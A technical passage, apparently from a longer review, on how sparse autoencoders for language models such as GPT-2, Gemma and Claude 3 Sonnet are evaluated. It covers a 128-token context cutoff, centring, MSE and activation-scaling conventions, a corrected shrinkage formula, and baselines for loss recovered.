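| | 7 | 138 | 137 | 125 |
| Latents that fired | 1 | 83% | 54% | 46% |
| | 7 | 100% | 95% | 96% |
| Explained variance | 1 | 98.4% | 92% | 95% |
| | 7 | 93.1% | 82% | 86% |
| MSE | 1 | not listed | 0.11 | 0.069 |
| | 7 | not listed | 1.1 | 0.81 |
| Prediction loss with reconstruction | 1 | 3.33 | 5.95 | 6.45 |
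| | 7 | 3.45 | 4.29 | 4.38 |

Marks judged that L0 and L1 agreed. He attributed the difference in how many latents fired to his small sample of 8,192 tokens. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since a latent that fires independently on one token in 10,000 has a 44% chance of never firing in a sample of that size.

At layer 1, the unexplained share of variance was 8% for Marks, five times the 1.6% for Bloom. On OpenWebText, Marks's share was still three times as large. The gap looks modest when reported as explained variance because both percentages are high.

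Marks was worried about the prediction loss. The intact GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.3, or a perplexity of 27. The perplexity would be 28 with Bloom's figure for layer 1, meaning the autoencoder had done almost no damage, but about 380 with Marks's first figure. Marks thought it equally likely that a bug in Bloom's code made the loss look too low or that a bug in his own made it look too high.

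### A cutoff at 128 tokens

The two went through the likely bugs. Marks wondered whether Bloom had counted padding, the filler added to short texts to make them all the same length. A model can predict padding almost perfectly, so including it would lower the average loss. Bloom suspected that his own figures came from a small, noisy final batch, but recalculating over more batches gave similar losses. He also had the model generate text with a reconstruction in place of the original activations. The text was about as good as usual, which he thought ruled out losses as high as Marks's.

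Bloom then suggested that Marks had recorded activations at the wrong point in the model or used different text. Marks had already checked that his activations matched those from the library Bloom used, and the rerun on OpenWebText addressed the possible difference in text. The rerun improved reconstruction at both layers, but prediction loss was slightly higher. Part of that increase could come from the intact model having a different loss on the first text, a figure Marks didn't give.

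When Bloom loaded one of Marks's autoencoders into his own code, it performed badly until he shifted the input by the decoder's offset. He first thought this was the explanation, but he withdrew it because the same correction helped only some of Marks's other autoencoders.

Logan Riggs, one of Cunningham's co-authors, found the cause by plotting performance against position in the text. The autoencoders worked well within the first 128 tokens and deteriorated sharply after that. Bloom had trained and evaluated them on stretches of 128 tokens, while Marks had evaluated them on texts of any length. Neuronpedia's configuration page for the layer 0 autoencoder, *0-RES-JB*, still lists the 128-token setting. When Marks cut his texts to 128 tokens, he could reproduce Bloom's results.

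The average therefore implicitly depends on text length, because longer texts contribute more positions beyond the cutoff. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the most GPT-2 can read at once, seven positions in eight lie beyond it. The two researchers' loss figures differed because their averages covered different positions, not because either had made an arithmetic mistake. The difference was hard to detect from the sparsity figures, since L0 on OpenWebText stayed within a few percent of Bloom's.

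Marks's own autoencoders for Pythia-70M didn't show the effect at the layer he plotted, although he too had trained on texts of at most 128 tokens. He guessed first that GPT-2 and Pythia represent position differently. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream before the first layer, so the activations used to train Bloom's autoencoders didn't include the vectors for later positions. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which encode position inside the attention calculation and add nothing directly to the residual stream. His second guess was that his training texts had varied in length, with the shorter ones padded on the left.

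A commenter in the same discussion blamed the combination of learned position vectors and short training texts, and predicted that changing either would fix the problem. The explanation is plausible, but nobody in the discussion tested it. Bloom said he would try training on longer texts.

If the explanation is right, it would also help explain how an autoencoder can capture 95% of the variance at layer 1 and still raise the loss to 6.45. An error in the position information could add little to the squared error yet disrupt attention in every later layer. Consistent with this, the damage was greater at layer 1 than at layer 7, which has fewer layers after it.

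### Why the missing mean hardly mattered

Marks had a different explanation for the gap in explained variance. He noticed that Bloom's code calculated variance by squaring the activations without first subtracting their mean, which makes the explained share look too high. Bloom agreed that this was a mistake, recomputed the figures with the mean subtracted, and got very similar results.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for formulas that divide average error by average variance. The average squared norm of the activations is V + ‖μ‖², where V is the total variance and μ the average activation. If u is the unexplained share on the uncentred formula, the centred share is

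u × (1 + ‖μ‖²/V)

The correction depends on the size of the mean relative to the variance and on the share that was initially unexplained. Applying it to Bloom's original figures would give the following values.

| ‖μ‖² relative to V | Layer 1, originally 98.4% | Layer 7, originally 93.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| Equal | 96.7% | 86.2% |
| Twenty times | 65.8% | −45.3% |

The last row has the same proportions as the four-activation example, where omitting the mean hid most of the error. Bloom's description, "very similar", fits the first row. Layer 1 is weak evidence about the size of the mean, because so little was unexplained there that even a mean as large as the middle row's would change the figure by less than two percentage points. Layer 7 is more informative, because if its figure changed by less than one percentage point, ‖μ‖² was less than about 15% of V.

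Other models and sites may well have a large mean activation, so Bloom's result doesn't justify skipping centring in general. GPT-2's oversized first-token activations may have made the correction from centring smaller in his case. Suppose one token in 128 has a very large activation of length N, always in the same direction. Those tokens add N²/128 to the average squared norm but, on their own, only N²/128² to the squared length of the mean. They therefore increase the variance far more than the mean, which shrinks the correction. This would apply only if Bloom's sample included first positions and his code averaged before dividing, neither of which he stated. Even then, the explained variance would depend largely on a handful of unusual tokens.

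Centring alone could explain Marks's first figures only if the squared mean were 3.9 times the variance at layer 1 and 1.6 times at layer 7, which Bloom's recalculation rules out. The remaining gap most likely comes from the longer texts, although Marks published no separate explained variance for short ones.

### Two versions of squared error

Bloom's post listed no MSE. When Marks asked for it, Bloom pointed him to his training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, but the MSE values there didn't match Marks's either. Bloom's code also computed a noticeably lower MSE for one of Marks's Pythia autoencoders than Marks had reported for any of his residual stream autoencoders.

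Marks attributed most of this to scale. He said that Bloom's code divided the squared error by the variance of the activations in the batch, while his own code left it in raw units. In his first run, the MSE at layer 1 was 0.11 with 8% of the variance unexplained, which implies a variance of about 1.4 per entry. At layer 7, the MSE was 1.1 with 18% unexplained, which implies a variance of about 6.1. The raw MSE is ten times higher at layer 7, but the larger variance accounts for a factor of about 4.4 and worse reconstruction for only about 2.3. Dividing by the variance removes the first factor and leaves errors of 0.08 and 0.18.

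The figures from the OpenWebText run imply variances of 1.4 and 5.8, nearly the same as those above. Marks's two columns are therefore consistent with each other, whatever else differed between the runs.

Both researchers had also averaged the squared error over the entries of each activation. Marks thought they were both wrong to do this, because the usual definition sums the errors over entries and averages only over tokens. His first-run figures become 84 and 845 under that definition. Averaging over entries divided the total squared error by 768 for GPT-2 and by 512 for Pythia-70M, so the same total would look one and a half times as large in Pythia.

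Marks did not consider the factor a big problem, but he noted that it made both sets of figures deceptively low. He said anyone who corrected it in training code would also have to raise the L1 penalty to match, and perhaps lower the learning rate. The definition he treated as usual was not universal, since Bricken and colleagues had used the same name for a mean over entries a few months earlier.

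### Which loss had Bloom trained on?

Dividing by the variance affected the training loss as well as the reported numbers, and Marks objected to its use in training. With this loss, a fixed λ favors sparsity more strongly in later layers, where activations tend to be larger.

Bloom's post gave the opposite account. Georg Lang had pointed out to him that squared error grows faster than the penalty as activations get larger, so a fixed λ encourages sparsity less strongly in later layers. Bloom thought this would explain why L0 rose from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9. Lang's argument holds for raw squared error and Marks's for error divided by variance, and a single training run can't have used both losses.

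A later commenter quoted a line of Bloom's code that fits neither. It divided the squared error by the activation's distance from the mean (the square root of the summed squares of the centred activation) rather than by the square of that distance. The commenter asked why the square root was there, and nobody answered.

If the quotation is accurate, the square root has the useful side effect of making the balance between the error term and the penalty independent of the activations' scale. Doubling the activations multiplies the squared error by four and the divisor by two, so the error term doubles, as the penalty does. Judging by the variances that Marks's figures imply, the activations at layer 7 are about 2.1 times the size of those at layer 1, so the three accounts lead to quite different conclusions about the same λ.

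| Error term in the loss | Account | Push for sparsity at layer 7 compared with layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Lang | about half |
| Squared error divided by variance | Marks | about double |
| Squared error divided by distance from the mean | the quoted line of code | equal |

The rise in L0 with depth can't settle whether the sparsity penalty grew stronger or weaker in later layers, because those layers may need more latents. The published coefficient of 0.00008 gave so little information that three people who had looked at the method, or at the code itself, disagreed on the question.

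Marks proposed a different loss, which his own training library already used:

‖x − x̂‖ + λ‖f‖₁

With the plain distance as the error term, this loss too keeps its balance when activations grow. To see how it affects a single latent with a decoder column of length 1, let a be the distance from the decoder's offset to the activation along that column, and r the error left in all other directions. The loss for that latent is

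√((a − f)² + r²) + λf

For λ below 1, the best f is λr/√(1 − λ²) less than a, or zero if a is smaller than that amount. With squared error, the shortfall was λ/2 in activation units. Here it is a fixed fraction of the remaining error r, about a tenth when λ is 0.1. The coefficient λ now has no units, so it should carry over between layers more easily.

The change has drawbacks. If the code computes the distance separately for each token, a token with ten times the error of another contributes ten times as much to the loss, instead of the hundred times it would contribute under squared error. Badly reconstructed tokens therefore have less influence on the loss. Marks also expected that larger activations might need a proportionally lower learning rate. He considered dividing the whole loss by the length of the activation to avoid this, but wasn't sure that it was a good idea.

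### Marks's advice on reporting

Marks concluded that MSE is hard to interpret and that researchers should perhaps report only explained variance. If they did report MSE, he thought they should sum the errors over entries. Reporting only explained variance would have removed the disputes about scale and dimension. But Marks had just found a mistake in how Bloom's code calculated explained variance, and researchers would still have had to agree on a formula for it and on which positions to average over.

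The prediction loss avoids those formulas, but the discussion showed that it is also hard to compare across models. One reader objected to Bloom calling his reconstructions pretty good, because the worst layer raised the loss by almost 0.3, roughly the difference on the Pile between Pythia-410M and the much larger Pythia-2.8B. Another commenter thought the point was probably right but the comparison loose, since Bloom had used OpenWebText and his model split text into tokens differently from the Pythia models. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens tends to give a higher loss. Bloom accepted that his reconstructions were good only compared with his earlier ones.

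Marks was torn about text length. He thought the metrics should reflect how well Bloom's autoencoders did on the task they were trained for, but anyone who attached them to GPT-2 and ran ordinary documents through it would soon get nonsense. He suggested reporting the rise in loss twice, once for texts of the training length and once for texts of any length. For layer 1 on OpenWebText, the two figures would be about 0.03 and about 3.1.

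## The scales the laboratories chose in 2024

In early 2024, people who had studied the same training method disagreed about whether Bloom's sparsity coefficient had a stronger effect in early or late layers. Over the following months, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained autoencoders on much larger models, and each handled activation scale differently. Arithmetic alone can convert most numbers between Anthropic's convention and DeepMind's, but not to or from OpenAI's.

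### Anthropic: an average norm of √d

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from April, describes a training setup that divides the whole dataset by one constant, chosen so that the average norm of an activation is √d, where d is its number of entries. The team wanted a given λ to mean the same thing for transformers of different sizes, and suggested λ = 5 as a default.

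The notes don't explain why √d serves this purpose. One argument for it is that an activation of length √d has an average squared projection of 1 onto a random direction, whatever d is. With λ at 5, the L1 penalty switches off latents whose projection is below λ/2, or 2.5. This cut-off is 2.5 times the typical projection onto a random direction in a model of any width.

The choice of target depends on the aim. Suppose an activation is the sum of 50 orthogonal latents of equal size. On the √d scale, each latent has size √(d/50), which is about 3.2 for 512 entries and 9.1 for 4,096. The penalty subtracts 2.5 from each latent in both models, which is 78% of its size in the narrow model and 28% in the wide one. With an average norm of 1, a given λ would remove the same share in both models, but the cut-off would no longer scale with chance overlap, so no single target holds both constant.

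Anthropic's results for small models still vary after scaling, even though all the runs used 131,072 latents and the same number of training steps.

| Activations | L0 at λ = 2 | L0 at λ = 5 | L0 at λ = 10 | Normalized MSE at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, feed-forward layer | 99.6 | 38.7 | 20.1 | 0.066 |
| Four-layer model, feed-forward layer | 264.0 | 69.9 | 26.5 | 0.125 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 81.6 | 33.2 | 8.7 | 0.163 |

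At λ = 5, L0 still differs by a factor of two. Scaling removes the arbitrary unit from λ, but activations still differ in how many latents it takes to reconstruct them. The notes list normalized MSE without a formula, and the sum of latent activations with a warning that it depends on the normalization.

The team judged changes to its setup mainly by training loss, because L0 could be unstable. In some cases, training twice as long with half as many latents changed the MSE and the sum of latent activations by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. That would look like a substantial improvement on a sparsity–fidelity curve.

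A month later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The paper cites the April notes for details but describes the target differently, as an average squared norm of d. The average squared norm equals the square of the average norm plus the variance of the norms, so the two targets agree only if every activation has the same norm.

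The difference is often small. If the norms have a standard deviation of 20% of their average, the two constants differ by 2%. But if one token in 1,024 has a norm 100 times that of the others, the squared-norm target makes all activations about three times smaller than the average-norm target does. The same λ then gives the sparsity penalty about three times as much weight relative to the reconstruction error, and the MSE on the scaled data is about nine times smaller for the same autoencoder.

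Anthropic's code probably used the average norm. The April notes give that target as a formula, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) repeats it with the same rationale. The version of *Scaling Monosemanticity* that Templeton and colleagues posted in 2026 still has the squared norm.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They reported that each used fewer than 300 latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance. Neither figure depends on the choice of constant, but the 65% depends on the formula used to calculate it, which they didn't give. They noted that their λ of 5 is meaningful only with their normalization. Since Anthropic keeps the size of Claude 3 Sonnet secret, nobody outside the company can convert that value to another convention.

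### OpenAI: every token at length 1

Gao and colleagues centred each activation by subtracting the mean of its entries, then scaled it to length 1 before computing errors. The normalized MSE they reported is the FVU of this normalized data.

After this normalization, every activation has a squared norm of exactly 1, so the denominator, the total variance, is 1 − ‖μ‖², where μ is the average normalized activation. An MSE of 0.1 gives a normalized MSE of 0.1 if μ is near zero, but 0.2 if ‖μ‖² is one half. When μ is near zero, every token has almost the same denominator, so the ratio of averages and the average of ratios nearly agree.

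The team trained on texts of only 64 tokens, so one in every 64 activations was the oversized one at the start of a text, unless the team excluded those.

Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula to autoencoders for GPT-4 that predicts normalized MSE from the number of latents and K. However many latents the autoencoder has, the predicted error never falls below about 0.20 with K at 32, or about 0.18 with K at 128. They suggested that part of the activations may be unstructured noise that an autoencoder can't learn. These minimums apply to normalized GPT-4 activations and could be higher or lower for an autoencoder trained on the raw activations.

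Anyone who uses the GPT-2 autoencoders OpenAI released has to repeat its preprocessing. Delisle and Tan did so and computed FVU for these autoencoders on the normalized inputs. As a result, their FVU figures for OpenAI's autoencoders have a different denominator from the rest, even though they ran all the autoencoders themselves.

### Google DeepMind: first the loss, then the data

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, rescaled the loss instead of the activations. Their Gated design uses one calculation to determine which latents are active and another to set their values, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first. The basic loss in the main text sums squared errors over entries, but according to an appendix, the code divided the error by the number of entries. For the standard autoencoders trained as baselines on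 Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, the code also divided the error by the average norm of the activations.

Conmy had already averaged the error over entries in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a December 2023 post, which he guessed would scale better. The division by the average norm was meant to help settings carry over between layers and models. It makes λ independent of the activations' scale, as does the line of code that a commenter quoted from Bloom's project.

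To convert λ for these baseline runs to Anthropic's scale, we multiply it by d^1.5. Gemma-7B's residual stream has 3,072 entries, so the factor is about 170,000, and a coefficient of 0.00003 in DeepMind's table is equivalent to about 5.1 on Anthropic's scale. This is nearly the same as the λ = 5 that Anthropic used for its residual stream autoencoder, which had an L0 of 33. Several of DeepMind's baseline autoencoders with the 0.00003 coefficient, at layers 6, 13 and 20, had an L0 between 18 and 39. The models are very different, so the similarity in L0 may be partly luck.

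The loss for the Gated autoencoders didn't divide by the average norm, so their λ coefficients are in yet another unit. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a Gated autoencoder with λ = 0.0005 and a baseline with λ = 0.00005 both had an L0 of about 28. Replacing the activations with reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 0.25 for the Gated autoencoder and 0.49 for the baseline, even though the baseline had 50% more latents. This comparison doesn't depend on the meaning of λ, because L0 and the rise in loss are defined the same way for both.

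Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported L0 and loss recovered for all their autoencoders, but not MSE or FVU. Readers can therefore compare fidelity without accounting for the training scale, though the scale still matters if they copy the settings.

For Gemma Scope, released in August, Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind scaled the activations by one constant per dataset to give them an average squared norm of 1. They contrasted this with scaling to an average norm of √d. They folded the constant into the released weights.

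They left start markers, end markers and padding out of both training and evaluation, which matters more for a squared-norm target than for an average-norm target. In the example with one huge activation per 1,024 tokens, including that activation raises the average norm by about 10% but more than triples the root of the average squared norm. Leaving such tokens out keeps the scaling constant close to the size of an ordinary activation. But the autoencoder isn't trained to reconstruct their activations, so a user who includes start markers in an evaluation may get a much worse score.

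### A misprinted formula for shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes active latents too small, and the reconstruction then tends to be too short as well, an effect researchers call shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured it with a number γ, the relative reconstruction bias. Dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest squared error that any single rescaling can achieve. If the reconstructions are already the right size, γ is 1, and if they are too short, it is below 1. The solution is

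γ = average of ‖x̂‖² ÷ average of x̂·x

Comparing the lengths of x̂ and x would be simpler but misleading. If rescaling x̂ cannot reduce the average squared error, and that error is 10% of the activations' average squared norm, then the reconstructions have 90% of that squared norm. They are therefore about 95% as long as the activations, even though there is no shrinkage to correct.

The first version of the paper contained an incorrect formula for γ. Sam Marks, who had rescored Bloom's autoencoders, checked it with a one-dimensional case in which the activation is 1 and the reconstruction is 1/2. The answer should be 1/2, but the printed formula gave 1/√3, or about 0.58. Rajamanoharan and his co-authors agreed and traced the mistake to their derivation, where they had confused the actual reconstruction error with the error left after the best rescaling. Confusing the two leads to

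√(average of ‖x̂‖² ÷ (average of ‖x‖² − average of ‖x − x̂‖²))

which gives 0.58 in Marks's example. They corrected both the definition and the formula, redrew the affected figure and thanked Marks in the revised paper.

The correction changed little, because the two formulas agree when there is no shrinkage. If g is the value from the mistaken expression, the correct value is 2g²/(1 + g²), so 0.9 becomes 0.895 and 0.8 becomes 0.78. Some baseline autoencoders for Gemma-7B are listed with a γ of about 0.72, where the formulas differ by 0.03. The Gated autoencoders mostly have values near 1, so the paper's claim that they largely avoid shrinkage still holds.

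Even the corrected γ depends on centring. Dividing activations and reconstructions by the same constant leaves γ unchanged, but subtracting the mean from both changes it. For the four activations worked through by hand, centred on (10, 0), γ is 0.99 before subtracting the mean and 0.75 after. The decoder's offset reproduces the large mean without using any latents, so the penalty doesn't shrink that part of the reconstruction, and its size hides the shrinkage in the rest. Because the corrected formula uses uncentred activations, a γ near 1 is weaker evidence that there is little shrinkage when the mean is large.

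### Llama Scope and SAELens

*Llama Scope* (2024) provides 256 autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, covering all 32 layers at two widths. Some are transcoders, which predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. OpenMOSS released the autoencoders, and its library keeps the scaling constant separate from the weights.

The Llama Scope team also changed how TopK chooses latents. Its autoencoders rank each latent by its value multiplied by the length of its decoder column. An ordinary TopK autoencoder ranks by value alone, so halving a latent's values and doubling its decoder column may push it out of the top K, even though its contribution stays the same. With Llama Scope's ranking, the selection no longer depends on how the weights divide scale between the encoder and the decoder.

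Delisle and Tan report that Llama Scope, like Gemma Scope, excludes start, end and padding tokens. They found that the Llama model's first positions put nearly all of the variance in one direction, so the exclusion matters for this model.

Many smaller groups train with SAELens, an open-source library that lets the user choose the normalization. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the library's guide, recommends the setting "expected_average_only_in" to match Anthropic's setup. Its example for the basic design combines this setting with Anthropic's λ of 5. Using the same λ on raw activations would give a much weaker penalty wherever norms are large. In Gemma-2-27B, the equivalent raw coefficient would be about 69 at layer 0 and 1,430 at layer 31, judging by the average norms measured on emotion stories.

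Other settings in the guide also depend on the scale of the activations. One experimental autoencoder design adds latents one at a time until the remaining error falls below a threshold. The library doesn't adjust that threshold for scale, so Decode Research warns that users may need values such as 10 or 50, depending on the model and layer.

The √d target has also spread to designs where Anthropic's reason for it doesn't apply. A TopK autoencoder activates K latents however its inputs are scaled, but Sam Stevens's (2025) guide to training autoencoders still recommends the target so that "the same value of k" means the same thing for transformers of different sizes.

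### What arithmetic can undo

The table lists the conventions. FVU and other relative errors are the same whether the team measured them before or after scaling by a dataset constant, because the constant cancels.

| Source | Scale during training | Reported reconstruction error | Constant folded into released weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, training notes | Average norm √d | Normalized MSE, formula not given; the constant cancels if it is a ratio | No public weights |
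| Templeton and colleagues | Average squared norm d, as written | Explained variance; the constant cancels | No public weights |
| Gao and colleagues | Each token centred over its entries and scaled to length 1 | FVU after normalization | Impossible; users repeat the preprocessing |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Activations unscaled; error term in the loss rescaled | None; L0 and loss recovered only | Nothing to fold |
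| Lieberum and colleagues | Average squared norm 1 | FVU; the constant cancels | Yes |
| *Llama Scope* | Dataset-wide, based on the average norm | The constant cancels from any relative error | Not by default; the library stores the average norm separately |
| SAELens, by Decode Research | User's choice | MSE and explained variance; the scale matters for the MSE | Depends on the release |

Converting between two dataset constants requires the activation dimension d and, for exact results, both the average norm and the average squared norm. Anyone can measure both averages on an open model without running the autoencoder. If activation vectors have 4,096 entries and fairly uniform norms, those norms are about 64 times larger on Anthropic's scale than on Gemma Scope's. A summed MSE of 0.1 on Gemma Scope's scale then becomes about 410 on Anthropic's, and an L1 coefficient of 5 on Anthropic's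 scale becomes about 0.08 on Gemma Scope's.

The same factor explains part of a large difference in JumpReLU training. Lieberum and colleagues used a smoothing width of 0.001 to learn the thresholds, while Anthropic used 2, a width 2,000 times larger, in its January 2025 setup. For activations with 4,096 entries, 0.001 becomes about 0.064 on Anthropic's scale, so scale accounts for a factor of 64 and leaves a real difference of a factor of about 31. Some of that may come from other differences between the setups, since Anthropic used a different sparsity penalty and let the smoothed gradient adjust all the weights, whereas DeepMind's method used it only for the thresholds.

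Per-token normalization divides each token's activation by its own length, so recovering the raw squared error means multiplying each token's error by that token's squared length before averaging. We can't do this from the published average because it doesn't show which tokens had the large errors.

Suppose 99 tokens have activations of the same length and one has an activation 30 times as long. The average error on normalized activations is 0.1 in both rows below. The last column gives the total raw squared error as a share of the total squared length.

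| Error on the long token | Error on each of the others | Average normalized error | Relative error on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.101 | 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.096 | 0.1 | 46% |

Calculating the error on the raw activations requires running the language model and the autoencoder again. For each token, the evaluation code subtracts the mean of the activation's entries, divides the result by its length, and records both values. It then passes the normalized activation through the autoencoder, restores the length and mean, and compares the result with the original activation. This makes the errors comparable, but the autoencoders still perform different tasks, because OpenAI's doesn't have to reconstruct each activation's mean and length, which the evaluation code supplies.

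Retraining autoencoders under one normalization convention avoids comparing errors measured on different scales. In June 2024, Anthropic trained its own Gated and TopK autoencoders to check the improvements that DeepMind and OpenAI had claimed. Both designs did significantly better than the standard L1 design on L0 and MSE, and they performed about equally well. This supports both laboratories' claims of improvement without relying on their published error figures.

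### Building the normalization into the autoencoder

Fengyuan Hu, who wrote the post that compared L0 with activation norms across the layers of GPT-2, tried in 2024 to solve the scale problem by changing the architecture. His autoencoder computes its latents as

f = tanh(ReLU(Wx + b + noise))

The tanh function keeps every latent below 1, and the decoder columns can have any length. Without the noise, the network could lower the penalty by making all latents tiny and the columns very long. Noise distorts small latents but hardly affects those near 1, where tanh is almost flat. Training therefore pushes each latent towards 0 or 1, so the sum of the latents is close to the number of active ones.

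Hu trained two sets of autoencoders with this design and two with the standard one, on 100 million activations per run. The new design weakened the link between norm and L0, and its effect on the language model's prediction loss was about the same as the standard design's. But its reconstruction error was slightly higher, and training took longer to converge.

Hu suspected that the decoder had to store information about length that latents normally carry. A latent limited to 1 can't represent both a weak and a very strong version of the same direction. He found that some decoder columns pointed in almost exactly the same direction, and he suggested that these might be copies with different lengths. If so, the design makes λ more consistent between layers but uses several latents for one direction.

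Hu also reported that the new reconstructions were almost as long as the original activations, and took this to mean that the design had little or no shrinkage. But an imperfect reconstruction should be somewhat shorter than the activation even without shrinkage, so the ratio of lengths alone can't show that shrinkage is gone.

Readers' main objection concerned sparsity. One pointed out that the comparison was unfair unless the two designs had similar L0 values. Hu replied that the averages were within a factor of two, but the reader said that such a gap makes a large difference to reconstruction, and asked for full curves or a pair with almost the same L0. Hu then added a comparison at layer 5, where L0 was nearly identical, and found no visible difference in the effect on prediction loss. This answers the objection for layer 5 but provides little evidence about the rest of the curve.

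Another reader asked for the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move when reconstructions replace activations. Hu had reported a score based on prediction loss, and readers disagreed about whether the two were equivalent. In general they aren't, because prediction loss compares the altered predictions with the token that came next rather than with the intact model's predictions. The two would rise equally on average only if the intact model's probabilities matched the true frequencies in the text.

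In the Gated results, replacing the activations at one attention layer of Gemma-7B with reconstructions lowered prediction loss from 2.54 to 2.43. Rajamanoharan and colleagues attributed the drop to a mismatch between their test text and Gemma's training text. By prediction loss, the autoencoder improved the model, whereas KL divergence can't be negative and would show only how much the model's predictions changed.

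Hu used loss recovered as the score, with zero ablation as the baseline. One reader doubted that dividing by this baseline made much sense and would have preferred the plain rise in loss, but acknowledged that Hu's version was the common one.

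## Loss recovered and the choice of baseline

Hu and his readers disagreed about the baseline, but they all judged the autoencoders by their effect on the model's predictions. Researchers turned to prediction loss because its unit doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. The unit is the nat when the loss is calculated with natural logarithms. A rise of 0.1 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next tokens falls by about 10%.

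Prediction loss also weights errors by how much they affect the model's predictions. Squared error counts errors of the same size equally in every direction, although later layers may depend heavily on one direction and not at all on another.

### Three runs over the same text

To calculate loss recovered, researchers run the language model three times. The first run leaves the model unchanged and gives the intact loss. In the second, the code takes each token's activation at the chosen place, passes it through the autoencoder, writes the reconstruction back, and lets the remaining layers carry on from there. In the third, it writes a baseline value instead, usually zeros. The score is

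loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_intact) ÷ (L_ablated − L_intact)

In the Gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the formula in this form. Karvonen and colleagues write it as (L_SAE − L_ablated) ÷ (L_intact − L_ablated), which is the same quantity rearranged. Both use zero ablation. A perfect autoencoder scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

Suppose a model's loss on a text is 3.3 with its original activations and 3.6 with an autoencoder's reconstructions. If zero ablation gives a loss of 10, the reconstructions raise the loss by 0.3, compared with 6.7 for ablation, so the loss recovered is 95.5%. If mean ablation gives a loss of 6, the comparison is 0.3 with 2.7, and the loss recovered is 88.9% for the same model, text and autoencoder.

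If the first team reports 95.5% against zero ablation and a second team reports 92% against mean ablation, the second team's autoencoder raises the loss less, despite its lower score. Mean ablation raises the loss by 2.7, and the second team's autoencoder raises it by 8% of that, or about 0.22. Converting one score into the other requires the intact loss and both ablation losses, which can't be worked out from a percentage alone.

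### Credit for the average activation

With zero ablation as the baseline, an autoencoder gets credit for reproducing the average activation, which the decoder's offset can do without any latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained standard autoencoders on Gemma-7B as baselines, and one of these, for the feed-forward output at layer 6, has an L0 of 0.2. At least four tokens in five therefore activate no latents, and their reconstruction is just the offset. This autoencoder still recovers 42% of the loss.

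Its loss of 2.68 reasonably approximates the loss under mean ablation at that layer. With this baseline, loss recovered for another autoencoder at the same place, with an L0 of 17, falls from 75% to 57%. Explained variance has the same weakness when its formula doesn't subtract the mean.

Mean ablation removes this credit, but the evaluator must choose which tokens to average over. A few very large first-token activations can pull the mean far from the activations of ordinary tokens, and substituting that mean at every position may raise the loss more than substituting a typical activation would.

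Mean ablation can also fail to raise the loss, which leaves no gap to recover. At the attention output of layer 27, the autoencoder that lowered Gemma-7B's loss to 2.43 scores 121% against zero ablation, although its L0 rounds to zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that replacing this output with its average also lowered the loss. If the loss under mean ablation is also close to 2.43, it is below the intact loss of 2.54, and the score becomes meaningless. A denser autoencoder at the same place would then score −28%, even though its loss of 2.40 is lower than both.

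### Why scores for the residual stream crowd near 100%

The following table gives Gemma-7B's loss after zero ablation at each place and layer in the Gated results. The intact loss is 2.54.

| Layer | Residual stream | Feed-forward output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.15 | 2.78 | 2.73 |
| 13 | 30.36 | 2.59 | 2.56 |
| 20 | 19.59 | 2.69 | 2.57 |
| 27 | 12.45 | 26.11 | 3.08 |

Zeroing the output of one attention or feed-forward layer usually raises the loss only slightly, because the residual stream still carries everything the other layers have added. Zeroing the residual stream itself deletes all of that, including the identity of the current token.

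A model that gave equal probability to each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a loss of ln(256,000), or 12.45. Zeroing the residual stream after layer 27, the last layer, produces exactly this loss, because nothing remains to favour one token over another. Zeroing it after layer 13 produces a loss of 30.36, which is far worse than uniform guessing, so the damaged model is giving high probability to wrong tokens.

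The likely reason is that the ablation spared some tokens. Gemma's layers have no bias terms, so they output zeros when given zeros. If the code had zeroed every position after layer 13, the residual stream would have stayed at zero to the end and the loss would again have been 12.45. One intact position, such as the start marker, is enough to change that. Attention copies information from it into the zeroed positions, normalization scales that information up to the standard size, and later layers process the result as if it came from the text.

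A standard autoencoder at layer 13 with an L0 of 14 raises the loss by 0.90 and scores 96.8% on loss recovered, but it would score 90.9% with a baseline loss of 12.45. Two teams can therefore both use "zero ablation" and still get different scores for the same weights.

When the gap between the baseline loss and the model's original loss is this large, good and bad autoencoders both score in the top few percent of the scale. For the residual stream at layer 6, a Gated autoencoder with an L0 of 2.2 raises the loss by 0.61 and scores 95.6%. Another with an L0 of 132 raises it by 0.0085 and scores 99.9%. The first raises the loss about 70 times as much as the second but scores less than five percentage points lower.

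### Scores from different places

The five standard autoencoders below also come from the Gemma-7B results, in order of loss recovered.

| Place | L0 | Rise in loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 14.3 | 0.900 | 96.8% |
| Feed-forward output, layer 27 | 20.5 | 1.166 | 95.1% |
| Feed-forward output, layer 20 | 15.8 | 0.030 | 79.1% |
| Attention output, layer 13 | 22.6 | 0.006 | 60.8% |
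| Feed-forward output, layer 13 | 1.4 | 0.030 | 32.8% |

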